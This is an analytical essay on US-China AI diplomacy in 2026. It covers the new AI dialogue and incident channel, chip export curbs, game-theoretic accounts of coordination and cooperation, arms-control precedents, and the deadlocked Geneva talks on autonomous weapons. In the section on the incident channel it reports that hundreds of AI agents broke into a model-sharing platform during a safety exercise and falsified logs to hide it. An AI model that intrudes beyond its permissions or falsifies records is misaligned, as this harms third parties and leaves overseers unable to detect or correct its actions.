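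The move from foreign-policy officials to economic ones came partly because David Sacks, the White House official responsible for AI, had left that post in March and the trade teams were already in regular contact. The new arrangement was better than Geneva in that Bessent and He had similar standing, met repeatedly and could speak for their presidents. But tariffs and minerals take up much of their time, and deciding which model behaviour counts as dangerous is technical work. Singer therefore wanted the US government to involve experts from AI companies, while staying alert to the companies' own interests.

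Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. On 25 September the White House announced a dialogue and an incident channel, with the next exchange due by November. Time had been very short, someone involved on the Chinese side told 玉渊谭天, so the two countries would take up specific issues in November. The account's list of likely business included:

- how to grade AI risks, and what counts as a major one or a serious loss of control
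- which incidents each government must report, how quickly, with what information, and what follows if it fails to
- how to bring AI governance into wider exchanges, with a full Chinese role and more countries involved.

Grading risks belongs to Saunders's phase of defining the problem, and almost three years after the Woodside summit it was still on a list of topics for discussion.

### What to call it, and how to count it

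The White House said that both governments had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese foreign ministry kept using "AI", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In November Trump was still saying that Xi liked his term.

This disagreement probably did little damage. Each president could use the name that suited his audience, and an ambiguous title does less harm than a week of arguing over one. The disagreement could matter more in a text that sets out when to use the incident channel, because the incidents that worried officials in 2026 involved systems far less capable than what researchers call superintelligence. Stephen Wu, an investment manager quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would answer on each side.

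Even the dialogue's starting date caused some confusion. The two governments first met on AI in Geneva in 2024, but *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網, counted the September session chaired by He and Bessent as the first. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the first meeting would take place and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told the reporter to ask the responsible department, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. Her ministry had led the Chinese delegation in Geneva, so her answer is consistent with the trade negotiators having taken over.

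### Chips for safety

Since Geneva, one possible bargain has been that the United States would relax its controls on advanced chips in return for China promising stronger safety measures. Singer argues that Washington should reject any such deal in 2026, as it did in 2024. He would rather limit the talks to extreme risks, where he thinks both countries gain from cooperating even without concessions.

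Fearon's point about compensation on a second issue and Stafford and Trager's deal to share technology both lend some support to linking chips and safety, and Chinese officials keep raising chips. But a government can't recall a chip after delivering it, and the safety promise it gets in return is easy to break and hard to check. An American official who believes that chips decide the race would therefore need a very strong promise to agree to the trade.

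Fudan University's analysis calls chips the most easily verified test of both sides' sincerity in the AI talks. By May, according to the analysis, Washington had reportedly approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a chip one step below the best, to about ten Chinese companies, with up to 75,000 chips for each. But the American rules required the sellers to pay part of the revenue to the US government and to send the chips through the United States for testing, and Chinese officials feared that someone might tamper with them on the way. Nvidia had not delivered any by late May, and Trump said China had declined to buy them because it wanted to develop its own.

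So the Trump administration was willing to sell some of what Singer would refuse to trade for safety. Beijing complains about the controls, but it was in no hurry to accept chips on American terms. Chinese-made accelerators, the chips that run AI models, made up more than 41% of shipments in the Chinese market in 2025. The Fudan analysis predicts that China will reject "conditional approval" as a substitute for fair access to the market. If that is right, China would not agree to much restraint in exchange for a few hundred thousand chips. Washington would have to give up some of its power to decide who gets them, which is a much larger concession.

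### The view from Chinese universities

Bessent says that the United States can talk to China about AI because it is in the lead. The Fudan analysis questions the size of that lead, citing Stanford University's AI Index, in which the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026 on Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences. In the same index, private investment in AI was about 23 times higher in the United States than in China. Neither number measures who would reach a decisive breakthrough first, but they make it easy for each government to pick the evidence it likes, which feeds mutual optimism.

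Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to approve talks. Chan also thought an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. These views are consistent, because a president who thinks he is winning has little to fear from talks and little reason to make concessions in them.

Chinese experts writing around the May summit mostly wanted modest steps. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University, called a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic. She proposed technical exchanges on testing, joint or parallel exercises, and a common terminology, and warned that one country might mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack by the other. Her agenda is close to Singer's. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to build on the Lima statement by bringing in Britain, France and Russia and turning it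 into detailed rules. He considered a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

The sharper disagreement is over who writes the rules. Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University, wrote that China would exchange incident reports and testing methods on a mutual basis, but would not let Washington bring it into frameworks that Americans alone had defined. She also worried that "AI security" would become an excuse to restrict open-source models, scientific exchange and the movement of researchers. The Fudan analysis quotes Bessent as saying that the United States would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI models and then release them worldwide. That gives Chinese officials reason to wonder whether a proposed safety limit is also a way to keep China behind the United States.

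Chinese experts differ on who should shape AI governance. Cai insists that it must not become a club of a few technological powers and wants developing countries included. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an old and well-connected think tank in Beijing, argues that only China and the United States have the capacity to lead the rest of the world towards an effective framework. None of these writers speaks for the government, but they help shape the debate around it.

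### Chip curbs on the way to Shenzhen

On 16 November, as Trump set off for Asia, the US Commerce Department announced that anyone shipping advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil would need an American licence, unless the chips were for a data centre run by an American company. Foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese firms also faced new requirements. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented foreign computing could make up a quarter of China's AI capacity by the end of 2026. The rules were due to take effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi.

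A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the US export rule economic coercion and a departure from what the two presidents had agreed, according to The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*. The Commerce Department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. If so, the Treasury, which leads the American side of the AI dialogue, also helped write the rule that China was protesting.

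The curbs may have been a bargaining move, since Trump has announced or threatened technology restrictions before earlier meetings with China, but there was also strong pressure at home. A scandal at Nvidia had drawn attention to chip smuggling, and Bessent was in an open dispute with the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, who favoured selling chips to China. Trump said that one side was friendly to China and the other wanted a "blowup", and that both views were acceptable. Officials in Beijing thought these divisions had led to the new curbs, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

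Building support at home is the one of Zartman's functions that the Americans have most clearly neglected. A Chinese negotiator who watched that dispute would have little reason to believe an American offer on chips, whoever made it. Democrats in the next Congress are also expected to push for stricter controls from January.

The meeting in Shenzhen went ahead despite the curbs. Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which Chinese leaders almost never do for a visitor, and China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) also reported that the two sides would draw up an action plan for a stable relationship. This is mild evidence that the AI dialogue can survive a quarrel over chips, but Xi's behaviour would also make sense if he mainly wanted to prevent further export controls and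 protect the trade truce, which runs out on 10 January 2027. Zhu Feng, a professor in Nanjing, called the meeting the friendliest of the year but did not expect it to change the American decision to compete with China.

Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, a change from September, when he had been reluctant to add any. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) pointed out that he gave no details of their content or timing. Trump also said that whoever wins in super intelligence wins. Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, concluded in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that the United States wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

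The guardrails would be a natural subject for the next session of the dialogue. 聯合新聞網 reported that both governments had confirmed a date of 27 November, and that their teams had been meeting in person and online to settle the agenda and the participants. Because this was announced in advance, it does not confirm that the session took place or who attended. A delay would not necessarily mean that the two governments had lost interest in AI. They also agreed in May to set up a Board of Trade, which both presidents badly wanted to show off, but it did not meet until 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

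## What can be agreed when neither side needs a deal

In two years the American and Chinese governments have affirmed that humans should control nuclear weapons, started a dialogue on AI, promised to set up an incident channel and, if Bessent is right, agreed that humans should take part in military decisions. None of these steps required either government to slow its AI companies or share its chips. That helps explain how they could agree during a comfortable stalemate, but it also makes the value of the agreements hard to judge.

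### Coordination and cooperation

Suppose two warships approach each other head-on in a narrow channel. Each captain can steer right or left, and they pass safely if both make the same choice. In each cell of the table, captain A's payoff comes first.

| | B steers right | B steers left |
|---|---|---|
| A steers right | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A steers left | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a *coordination problem*. Once the captains have agreed to steer right, neither gains by steering left and causing a collision, so they don't need inspectors or penalties to enforce the agreement.

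Now suppose two governments promise not to train any AI model above a certain size.

| | B keeps the limit | B breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A breaks the limit | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a *cooperation problem*. With these payoffs it is the prisoner's dilemma again, because each side gains one by cheating. Both will probably end up with a payoff of 1 unless each expects the other to catch and punish cheating. In 1982 the political scientist Arthur Stein drew a similar distinction between states that want to avoid the same outcome and states that want the same outcome but are tempted to cheat.

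A comfortable stalemate is a much smaller obstacle to coordination than to limits. In the illustrative race between A and B, at a disaster risk of 5%, A expected 61.5 and B expected 42.5 without a deal, and no division of the prize could satisfy both. If they keep racing but set up a telephone line that costs each of them 0.1 and cuts the risk to 4%, A expects 63.1 and B expects 43.9. Both gain because they can race as they would have without a deal, but at a lower risk of disaster. If the line makes them feel safe enough to race faster, though, the gain could disappear.

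Governments can still argue over which rule to coordinate on. For example, each may want its own definition of an AI incident. But the government that loses the argument has a reason to follow the chosen rule anyway.

### Why a good record may mean little

In the early 1990s the American legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that governments keep most of their treaties most of the time. They thought violations usually happen because the text is unclear or the government lacks the means to comply. On this view, clear drafting and technical help matter more than punishment.

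In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom defined the depth of a treaty as how far it moves a state from what it would have done otherwise. A country that plans to build 100 missiles will comply with a limit of 120 without changing its plans, but it has a reason to cheat on a limit of 50, so the other side needs some way to punish it. Governments that can't punish each other will therefore tend to sign shallow treaties, and researchers will find few violations.

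Depth is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a government would have done without the treaty. A country might plan 100 missiles only because it expects a limit of 120. Still, the argument is a good reason not to treat compliance with the US-China understandings as evidence that the two governments could keep a deeper deal.

One reply is that shallow agreements can deepen. In Helsinki in 1975, European and North American governments promised to give 21 days' notice of military exercises involving more than 25,000 troops. In Stockholm in 1986, they lowered the threshold to 13,000, doubled the notice period and accepted inspections they had no right to refuse. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer didn't require cuts in harmful chemicals, but governments agreed in 1987 to halve the use of some of them and in 1990 to phase them out.

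Interests had changed in both cases. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in Moscow in 1985 and was more willing than his predecessors to let inspectors in. Scientists announced the hole in the ozone layer the same year, and chemical companies were soon developing substitutes. The 1992 climate convention also started without binding cuts, but the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol that added them. A shallow agreement probably helps governments act quickly once they want a stronger one, but it's less clear that it makes them want one.

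In 1998 Downs, Rocke and Barsoom suggested starting with a few keen states, having them agree on demanding terms and admitting others later. This is a sensible way to build a large treaty, but it doesn't help much when a deal needs both the United States and China and neither is keen.

Shallow agreements can also use up time. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist quoted in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), thinks Xi's aim in the three summits of 2026 was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". If China expects its position to improve, as its investment in its own chips suggests, a series of friendly meetings suits it. Washington could use the same tactic if it expects its lead to grow.

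### What the two governments have said

None of the US-China outputs on AI is a treaty. They differ a good deal in how firmly the two governments have stated them.

| Output | Key words | Form | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Accounts of the Lima meeting from both governments | No change in declared American policy |
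| Dialogue, September 2026 | "exchange views on risks and benefits" | Lists of summit outcomes from both governments | A meeting in November |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | "a bilateral communication channel" | The same two lists | Officials to send and receive warnings |
| Military understanding, November 2026 | "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | A television interview with Bessent | Unclear |
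| Guardrails, November 2026 | "some joint guardrails, the two of us" | Trump's remarks to reporters | Nothing yet |

The nuclear statement committed the United States to almost nothing new. Washington had made the same promise with Britain and France in 2022, and Congress put a similar policy into a defence law a month after the Lima meeting. China conceded slightly more, because it had not joined the 2022 promise. But the 2022 text was broader, covering actions critical to "informing" and carrying out a nuclear decision, whereas the Lima statement covers only the decision to use the weapons. A government would therefore still be keeping its word if an AI system wrongly warned its president of incoming missiles and he had five minutes to decide what to do. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Sandia National Laboratories, April 2025)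 described the outcomes of the official US-China talks on AI as modest.

The two governments' texts on the September outputs are so similar that officials probably negotiated them together. The White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), said the countries had "established" the dialogue and would hold the next exchange "by November 2026". Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) said they "agree on the establishment" of a dialogue and would hold the next exchange "in November 2026". Apart from those phrases, the main difference is that one text uses "SI" and the other "AI". Both texts say the governments agreed to establish the incident channel, so in September it was planned but not yet operating.

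The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but analysts thought its working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought the results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. VOA, the US government's broadcaster, reported him as saying that the United States leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If so, neither side has much reason to accept a limit.

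The November understanding is the hardest to assess, because Bessent gave several versions of it in one interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

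If a general orders an attack by 500 drones that choose their own targets, a human was involved in launching it. The attack would satisfy Bessent's last version but probably violate the first. A Pentagon directive, updated in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't require a person to approve each target. The first version would therefore require more of the American armed forces than their own rules do, while the last would require very little.

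VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. The Chinese account in Xinhua attributes the remark about human control to Xi alone and applies it to AI in general. It reports agreement only on the action plan for the two sides' relationship. Xi may have accepted the military principle privately and preferred not to publish it, or Bessent may have turned a general remark into an agreement. Until Beijing confirms the agreement, it is best treated as an American description of a conversation.

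Bessent also said that the agreement has "nothing to do with competition". Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would probably consider that a sign of how little it requires. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, supports the principle but told VOA that commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure unless governments define which decisions humans must make. He added that the Chinese military wants AI partly to decide faster than its opponents. Human approval may not make anyone safer if the person has only ten seconds to review a machine's recommendation.

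### What the incident channel still lacks

Each government has to learn of an AI incident before it can warn the other. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need dedicated technical staff. He suggested the staff could work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies.

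The United States has some of what it would need to warn another government about an AI incident. A California law passed in 2025 gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state agency, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Fifteen days is reasonable for a regulator collecting evidence but much too long for a government trying to stop another from retaliating by mistake.

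Companies may not know what has happened either. During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. OpenAI says it took about a week to work out that its agents were probably responsible. If they had attacked a Chinese company instead, the White House might have had nothing to tell Beijing for most of that week.

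Experts also disagree about the threshold. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country, which would have covered several incidents in 2026. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and would bring in both countries' leaders quickly if an incident affected nuclear command systems. A low threshold would give officials practice at using the channel but would also produce many warnings about minor break-ins.

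Choosing a telephone number and a working language is a coordination problem, but reporting honestly is partly a cooperation problem. Suppose a Chinese company's agent gets into an American power company's network. A quick warning from Beijing might prevent the Americans from mistaking the intrusion for an attack by the Chinese military, but Beijing would also be admitting fault and revealing something about what the agent can do. If the Americans are about to discover the intrusion anyway, Beijing has good reason to call. If they may never notice, it will be tempted to say nothing. The channel will therefore probably work best for incidents that the other side would soon discover.

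The government that receives a warning has a related problem, because a deliberate attacker would also say "it was an accident". Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in periods of tension, but only if both sides protect the sensitive information passed through it. Hopes for November were modest. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University called a conversation about risk "the low-hanging fruit", and other experts told VOA that exchanging information about recent incidents would be enough to show that both governments were serious.

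### Warships and telephone lines

The United States and the Soviet Union tried something similar at sea. In the 1960s their ships and aircraft followed each other closely and sometimes pretended to attack. In May 1967 an American destroyer, the USS *Walker*, collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972.

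The agreement required ships to stay far enough from ships they were watching to avoid a collision, and it barred crews from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side. The navies agreed on signals for announcing manoeuvres and met every year to review incidents. They left out submerged submarines and did not set a fixed minimum distance, although the Soviet side wanted one. The agreement was legally binding, but it did not limit the size of either navy or where it could sail.

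Sean Lynn-Jones, who studied the agreement in 1985, called it a quiet success. Serious incidents became less common, and the yearly meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Some of the improvement may have come from better relations in the early 1970s. But rules for avoiding accidents don't help much when one side intends to make contact. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the two governments disagreed about whether the Americans had a right to be there.

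Similar American arrangements with China have worked less well. The two militaries agreed in 1998 to consult on safety at sea, but when a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach a Chinese official who would take their calls. The two defence ministries agreed on a direct telephone link in 2008. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined.

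The American and Chinese militaries adopted rules of behaviour for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014 and 2015, but these didn't solve the problem either. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. Beijing blames American flights near its coast.

One explanation is that the US and China disagree about what they are coordinating on. American officials want surveillance near China to be safe, while Chinese officials want it to stop. A reliable telephone line makes surveillance less risky, so Beijing sees it as helping the Americans. China has also found that it can protest by refusing to talk and lose little by doing so. It cancelled several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, and resumed them after the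 Woodside summit. In September 2026 the two militaries were still promising to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua.

AI incidents may be easier to agree on in one respect, because companies in both countries have agents that could cause one, so each country can expect to be the caller at some point. But Beijing could suspend the AI channel over chip curbs, just as it suspended military talks over Taiwan. The naval agreement survived years of bad relations partly because naval officers ran it and had their own reasons to meet. Triolo's suggestion of using technical staff in safety institutions is closer to that model than a channel that depends on Bessent and He Lifeng, who also negotiate tariffs.

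### Three binding treaties

Governments have sometimes accepted binding limits on weapons without first reaching a painful stalemate. In the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, twelve states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, banned military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent. Any of them could inspect another's stations at any time. Seven of the twelve had territorial claims there, some of them overlapping, which the treaty froze without settling. Antarctica had little military value and no resources that anyone could profitably extract. A 1991 protocol to the treaty added a ban on mining.

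The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a more worrying example. President Richard Nixon had renounced American biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers thought the weapons were unreliable and added little to a nuclear arsenal. The United States therefore gave up very little by signing the convention. The convention did not provide for inspections, and after signing it the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992.

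The text both governments signed was shallow for the Americans but deep for the Soviets, who still wanted the weapons. An American official in 1972 could easily have assumed that his Soviet counterparts also saw little value in the weapons. American commanders could make a similar mistake with AI. If they see no use for a fully autonomous attack, they may underestimate how much a Chinese commander who fears losing contact with his forces would value one.

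The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers bans laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. The United States was developing lasers that could damage eyesight, and a Chinese company was offering a portable one for sale, so some armies did have to give something up. But no army depended on such weapons, and the protocol still allowed lasers for measuring distances, guiding bombs and disabling sensors. The Red Cross and several governments had also persuaded many people that deliberately blinding soldiers was repugnant.

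In all three cases, at least some of the major powers placed little value on what they gave up, or did not yet know its value, and they had other ways of doing the same job. Each ban covered a fairly distinct place, type of weapon or purpose, although the Soviet programme shows that a clear ban is not much use if nobody can check compliance.

AI as a whole has little in common with Antarctica in 1959. A 2021 paper from CNAS, a Washington think tank, compares AI to computers or the internal combustion engine rather than to a discrete technology such as missiles. The same software can plan deliveries or an invasion, and armies already value AI that finds targets and speeds up decisions. Frontier AI resembles Antarctica even less, because companies earn a great deal from it and Trump believes that whoever wins the race wins everything.

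Some uses of AI may still fit the pattern. Most leaders have little interest in letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons, since that would take the most important decision in a war away from them. But the idea isn't worthless to everyone. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure it could retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. Most accounts say that a few officers in a bunker still had to act, but much of the system was automatic. Russia was not part of the Lima statement. Vladimir Putin had a good opportunity to join it when he met Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The three presidents affirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but the text published by Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI.

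## Deadlock under a consensus rule: the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

In the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, Russia and the United States had another chance to accept limits on military AI. The members of the CCW held their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. These conferences take place every five years, and members can use them to start negotiating a new protocol. Most members wanted one on autonomous weapons, but they needed the consent of all 128.

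### How one state can hold up 127

Suppose that each of 127 states would gain 40 from a strict text and 10 from a weak one, and would lose 5 for every year without either. The last state would gain 1 from the strict text and 3 from the weak one, and would lose only 0.1 for each year of delay. All 128 prefer the strict text to nothing, so there is a zone of agreement. But the last state can wait almost 20 years for the weak text and still do better than if it accepted the strict one now. The others would do worse by waiting more than six years for the strict text than by accepting the weak one now. If everyone knows this, the 127 may as well take the weak text now.

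If a two-thirds vote were enough, the 127 states would adopt the strict text at once, and the last state would have to decide whether to join. Under a consensus rule, the result depends mostly on the state that loses least from delay, and no text will be adopted if that state would lose from any of them.

Blocking is also easy. A government that votes no in the UN General Assembly appears on a public list, but in the CCW a delegate only has to object, sometimes in a closed room. Other governments that dislike the proposal can keep quiet and let the objector take the blame. Agreement also gets harder as the number of parties grows. If each of the 128 parties had an independent 1% chance of objecting, a proposal would pass only about 28% of the time.

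A serious argument for the consensus rule is that it keeps the major military powers in the talks. They would probably not attend if others could outvote them, and a text they have accepted is more likely to affect what their armies do. The rule also gives a veto to states that want strict limits on weapons. In 2011 the United States backed a CCW protocol that would have banned only older cluster munitions, and about 50 states refused it because many of them had already accepted a stronger ban elsewhere.

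### From informal meetings to agreed elements

CCW members first met informally on autonomous weapons in May 2014. They set up the group of governmental experts at their next review conference (UN, *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference*, 2016). The group's first session, planned for August 2017, was cancelled because some members had not paid their dues. In 2019 the experts agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. In March 2022, shortly after invading Ukraine, Russia objected to the agenda, so the group had to meet informally.

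In 2023, fourteen delegations, including Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines, proposed a complete draft protocol (Reaching Critical Will, *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*). The members did not agree to negotiate on it. They asked the experts for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (mandate reprinted in UN, 2025). Both camps could accept this wording because an instrument can be a treaty or a set of guidelines.

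By 2025 even routine meetings had become difficult. That year's meeting of CCW members lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. The meeting's Ugandan president had taken the job on the understanding that the session would be short, and delegates skipped the general debate.

The experts finished their elements and adopted them by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), the elements exclude weapons for which a person has chosen the specific target and the time of attack. They call for states to use autonomous weapons under a responsible human command, limit the types of target, the area and the duration of an operation, and be able to switch the weapons off where feasible. States should also guard against biased data and operators who trust the machine too much.

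The Red Cross complained that the experts had mostly restated general principles of existing law and had not agreed on what to prohibit. According to RBC-Ukraine, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft late in the talks, and between them removed a requirement that a human check targets identified by AI before a strike. Two months later in Shenzhen, Bessent said that humans should always be involved in such decisions, a principle that the deleted requirement would have been one way to put into practice.

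### The conference of November 2026

On 4 November the United States proposed five years of work on a non-binding text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama replied on 13 November by proposing to negotiate a protocol within a year. They argued that negotiators should settle the remaining disagreements without first discussing them all again.

| Proposal | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
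|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft by the 2027 meeting of members | 25 in 2027 |
| Draft in a conference document | New protocol | Draft by the 2028 meeting of members | 15 a year |
| Adopted on 21 November | Instrument of undecided legal nature | Report to the 2028 meeting of members | 10 a year |

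The conference stalled on its first morning. Russia blocked the agenda by objecting to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the session, and no other state backed it, IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reported. Campaigners suspected Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its conduct in Ukraine. The Russian delegation said the EU had been making political statements.

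The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, cancelled some formal meetings and moved the talks behind closed doors. On Thursday the Russians asked for changes to the draft report, including some to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. On the last day the Egyptian delegation shouted at Thöni because several states that had not joined the convention had been shut out of the talks. The delegates finished after 4 a.m. on Saturday without adopting an agenda or rules of procedure. They also did not review how the existing protocols were working, which is the main purpose of a review conference.

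They did agree that the experts should "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. The experts will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027. In 2028 they are to recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether it should be a binding protocol.

### Who blocked what

The final document does not name the states that objected, and press reports differ on who was to blame. Reuters's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reported that Russian opposition weakened the result, but that the United States and Israel also opposed binding rules. Activists quoted in AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) blamed both Russia and the United States, but complained mainly about Russian obstruction. Løvold (2026), who works for a fund that supports a treaty, blames both countries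 in the title of *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, but says it was Russia that refused the word "negotiate". Thöni said only that "some delegations" had objected to the word.

According to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, diplomats told the Guardian that the Russians had acted in bad faith while the Americans had looked for wording everyone could accept. Russia did most of the visible blocking, so the United States could oppose a binding mandate without having to block one alone. If Russia had given way, the Americans might have accepted the mandate or objected to it themselves.

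The European position is less clear. The Guardian reported in early November that France and Germany were among 50 states calling for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). After the conference, the paper listed both countries with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as preferring a non-binding agreement. France was also trying to build support for a mixture of binding and non-binding provisions, which may partly explain the discrepancy.

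The Guardian also counted China among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one. But in October China abstained on the General Assembly's call for negotiations, and Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French researcher, described its position as "carefully cultivated ambiguity". In earlier Geneva papers China supported banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but defined them so narrowly that hardly any would qualify. A weapon would have to be impossible to switch off once launched, for instance. China could therefore support such a ban and still develop most of the weapons its army might want.

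India voted against the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. It has called a binding treaty premature and wants the discussion to stay in the CCW, where it has a veto. Nobody seems to have reported India as a leading opponent in November, but that is weak evidence of what it would have accepted, because under a consensus rule a state can stay quiet while others block an agreement.

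### The case against a new treaty

Russia is one of the governments that consider existing humanitarian law sufficient, according to The Insider. That law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. A weapon that can't be used within those rules is already illegal to use, so a new ban would either repeat the law or prohibit weapons that an army could use lawfully.

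The United States makes a similar argument and adds that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians, for example by letting a missile recognise an ambulance and turn away. American officials also prefer guidelines because governments can apply them without waiting for ratification and update them as the technology changes.

Military need is probably the bigger obstacle. Warships have had automatic guns against incoming missiles since about 1980, because a sailor can't react fast enough. In Ukraine, both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, and a drone that can finish its attack alone is much harder to stop. An army that gave up such drones would also have trouble checking that its opponent had done the same, since autonomous and remotely piloted drones may differ only in their software.

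The Red Cross proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects the user cannot predict, and restricting the rest. Most of these weapons, such as an automatic gun that shoots down missiles, would remain legal. The Red Cross argues that a commander can't judge whether an attack will harm civilians disproportionately without knowing roughly what the weapon will hit. Its legal adviser Georgia Haines warned that current systems are poor at understanding context, which makes mistaken targets very likely. A system might, for example, mistake a pipe in a man's hands for a rifle.

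The opponents' legal argument is weakest against the ban on unpredictable weapons. If international law already prohibits them, a protocol repeating the prohibition would place few new limits on Russia and the United States, and governments have added a specific ban to the general law before, for blinding lasers. Their resistance suggests that they think the law allows some of these weapons, or that they fear other states would stretch the word "unpredictable" to cover anything with machine learning in it. The second fear is reasonable, because predictability is a matter of degree, but it is a reason to word the protocol carefully, and the seven states were asking for time to draft one.

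The ban on targeting people is a harder case, because an army whose drones have lost contact with their pilots would want the drones to attack soldiers as well as tanks.

### Progress or delay?

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said the way to a binding treaty was "still open; it's not closed", according to A News. She also admitted that one could see the glass as half empty, because Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026. The new mandate goes further than the old one, which gave the experts three years to list elements of an instrument. They now have two years to write it. The US plan would not have produced a first version until 2029.

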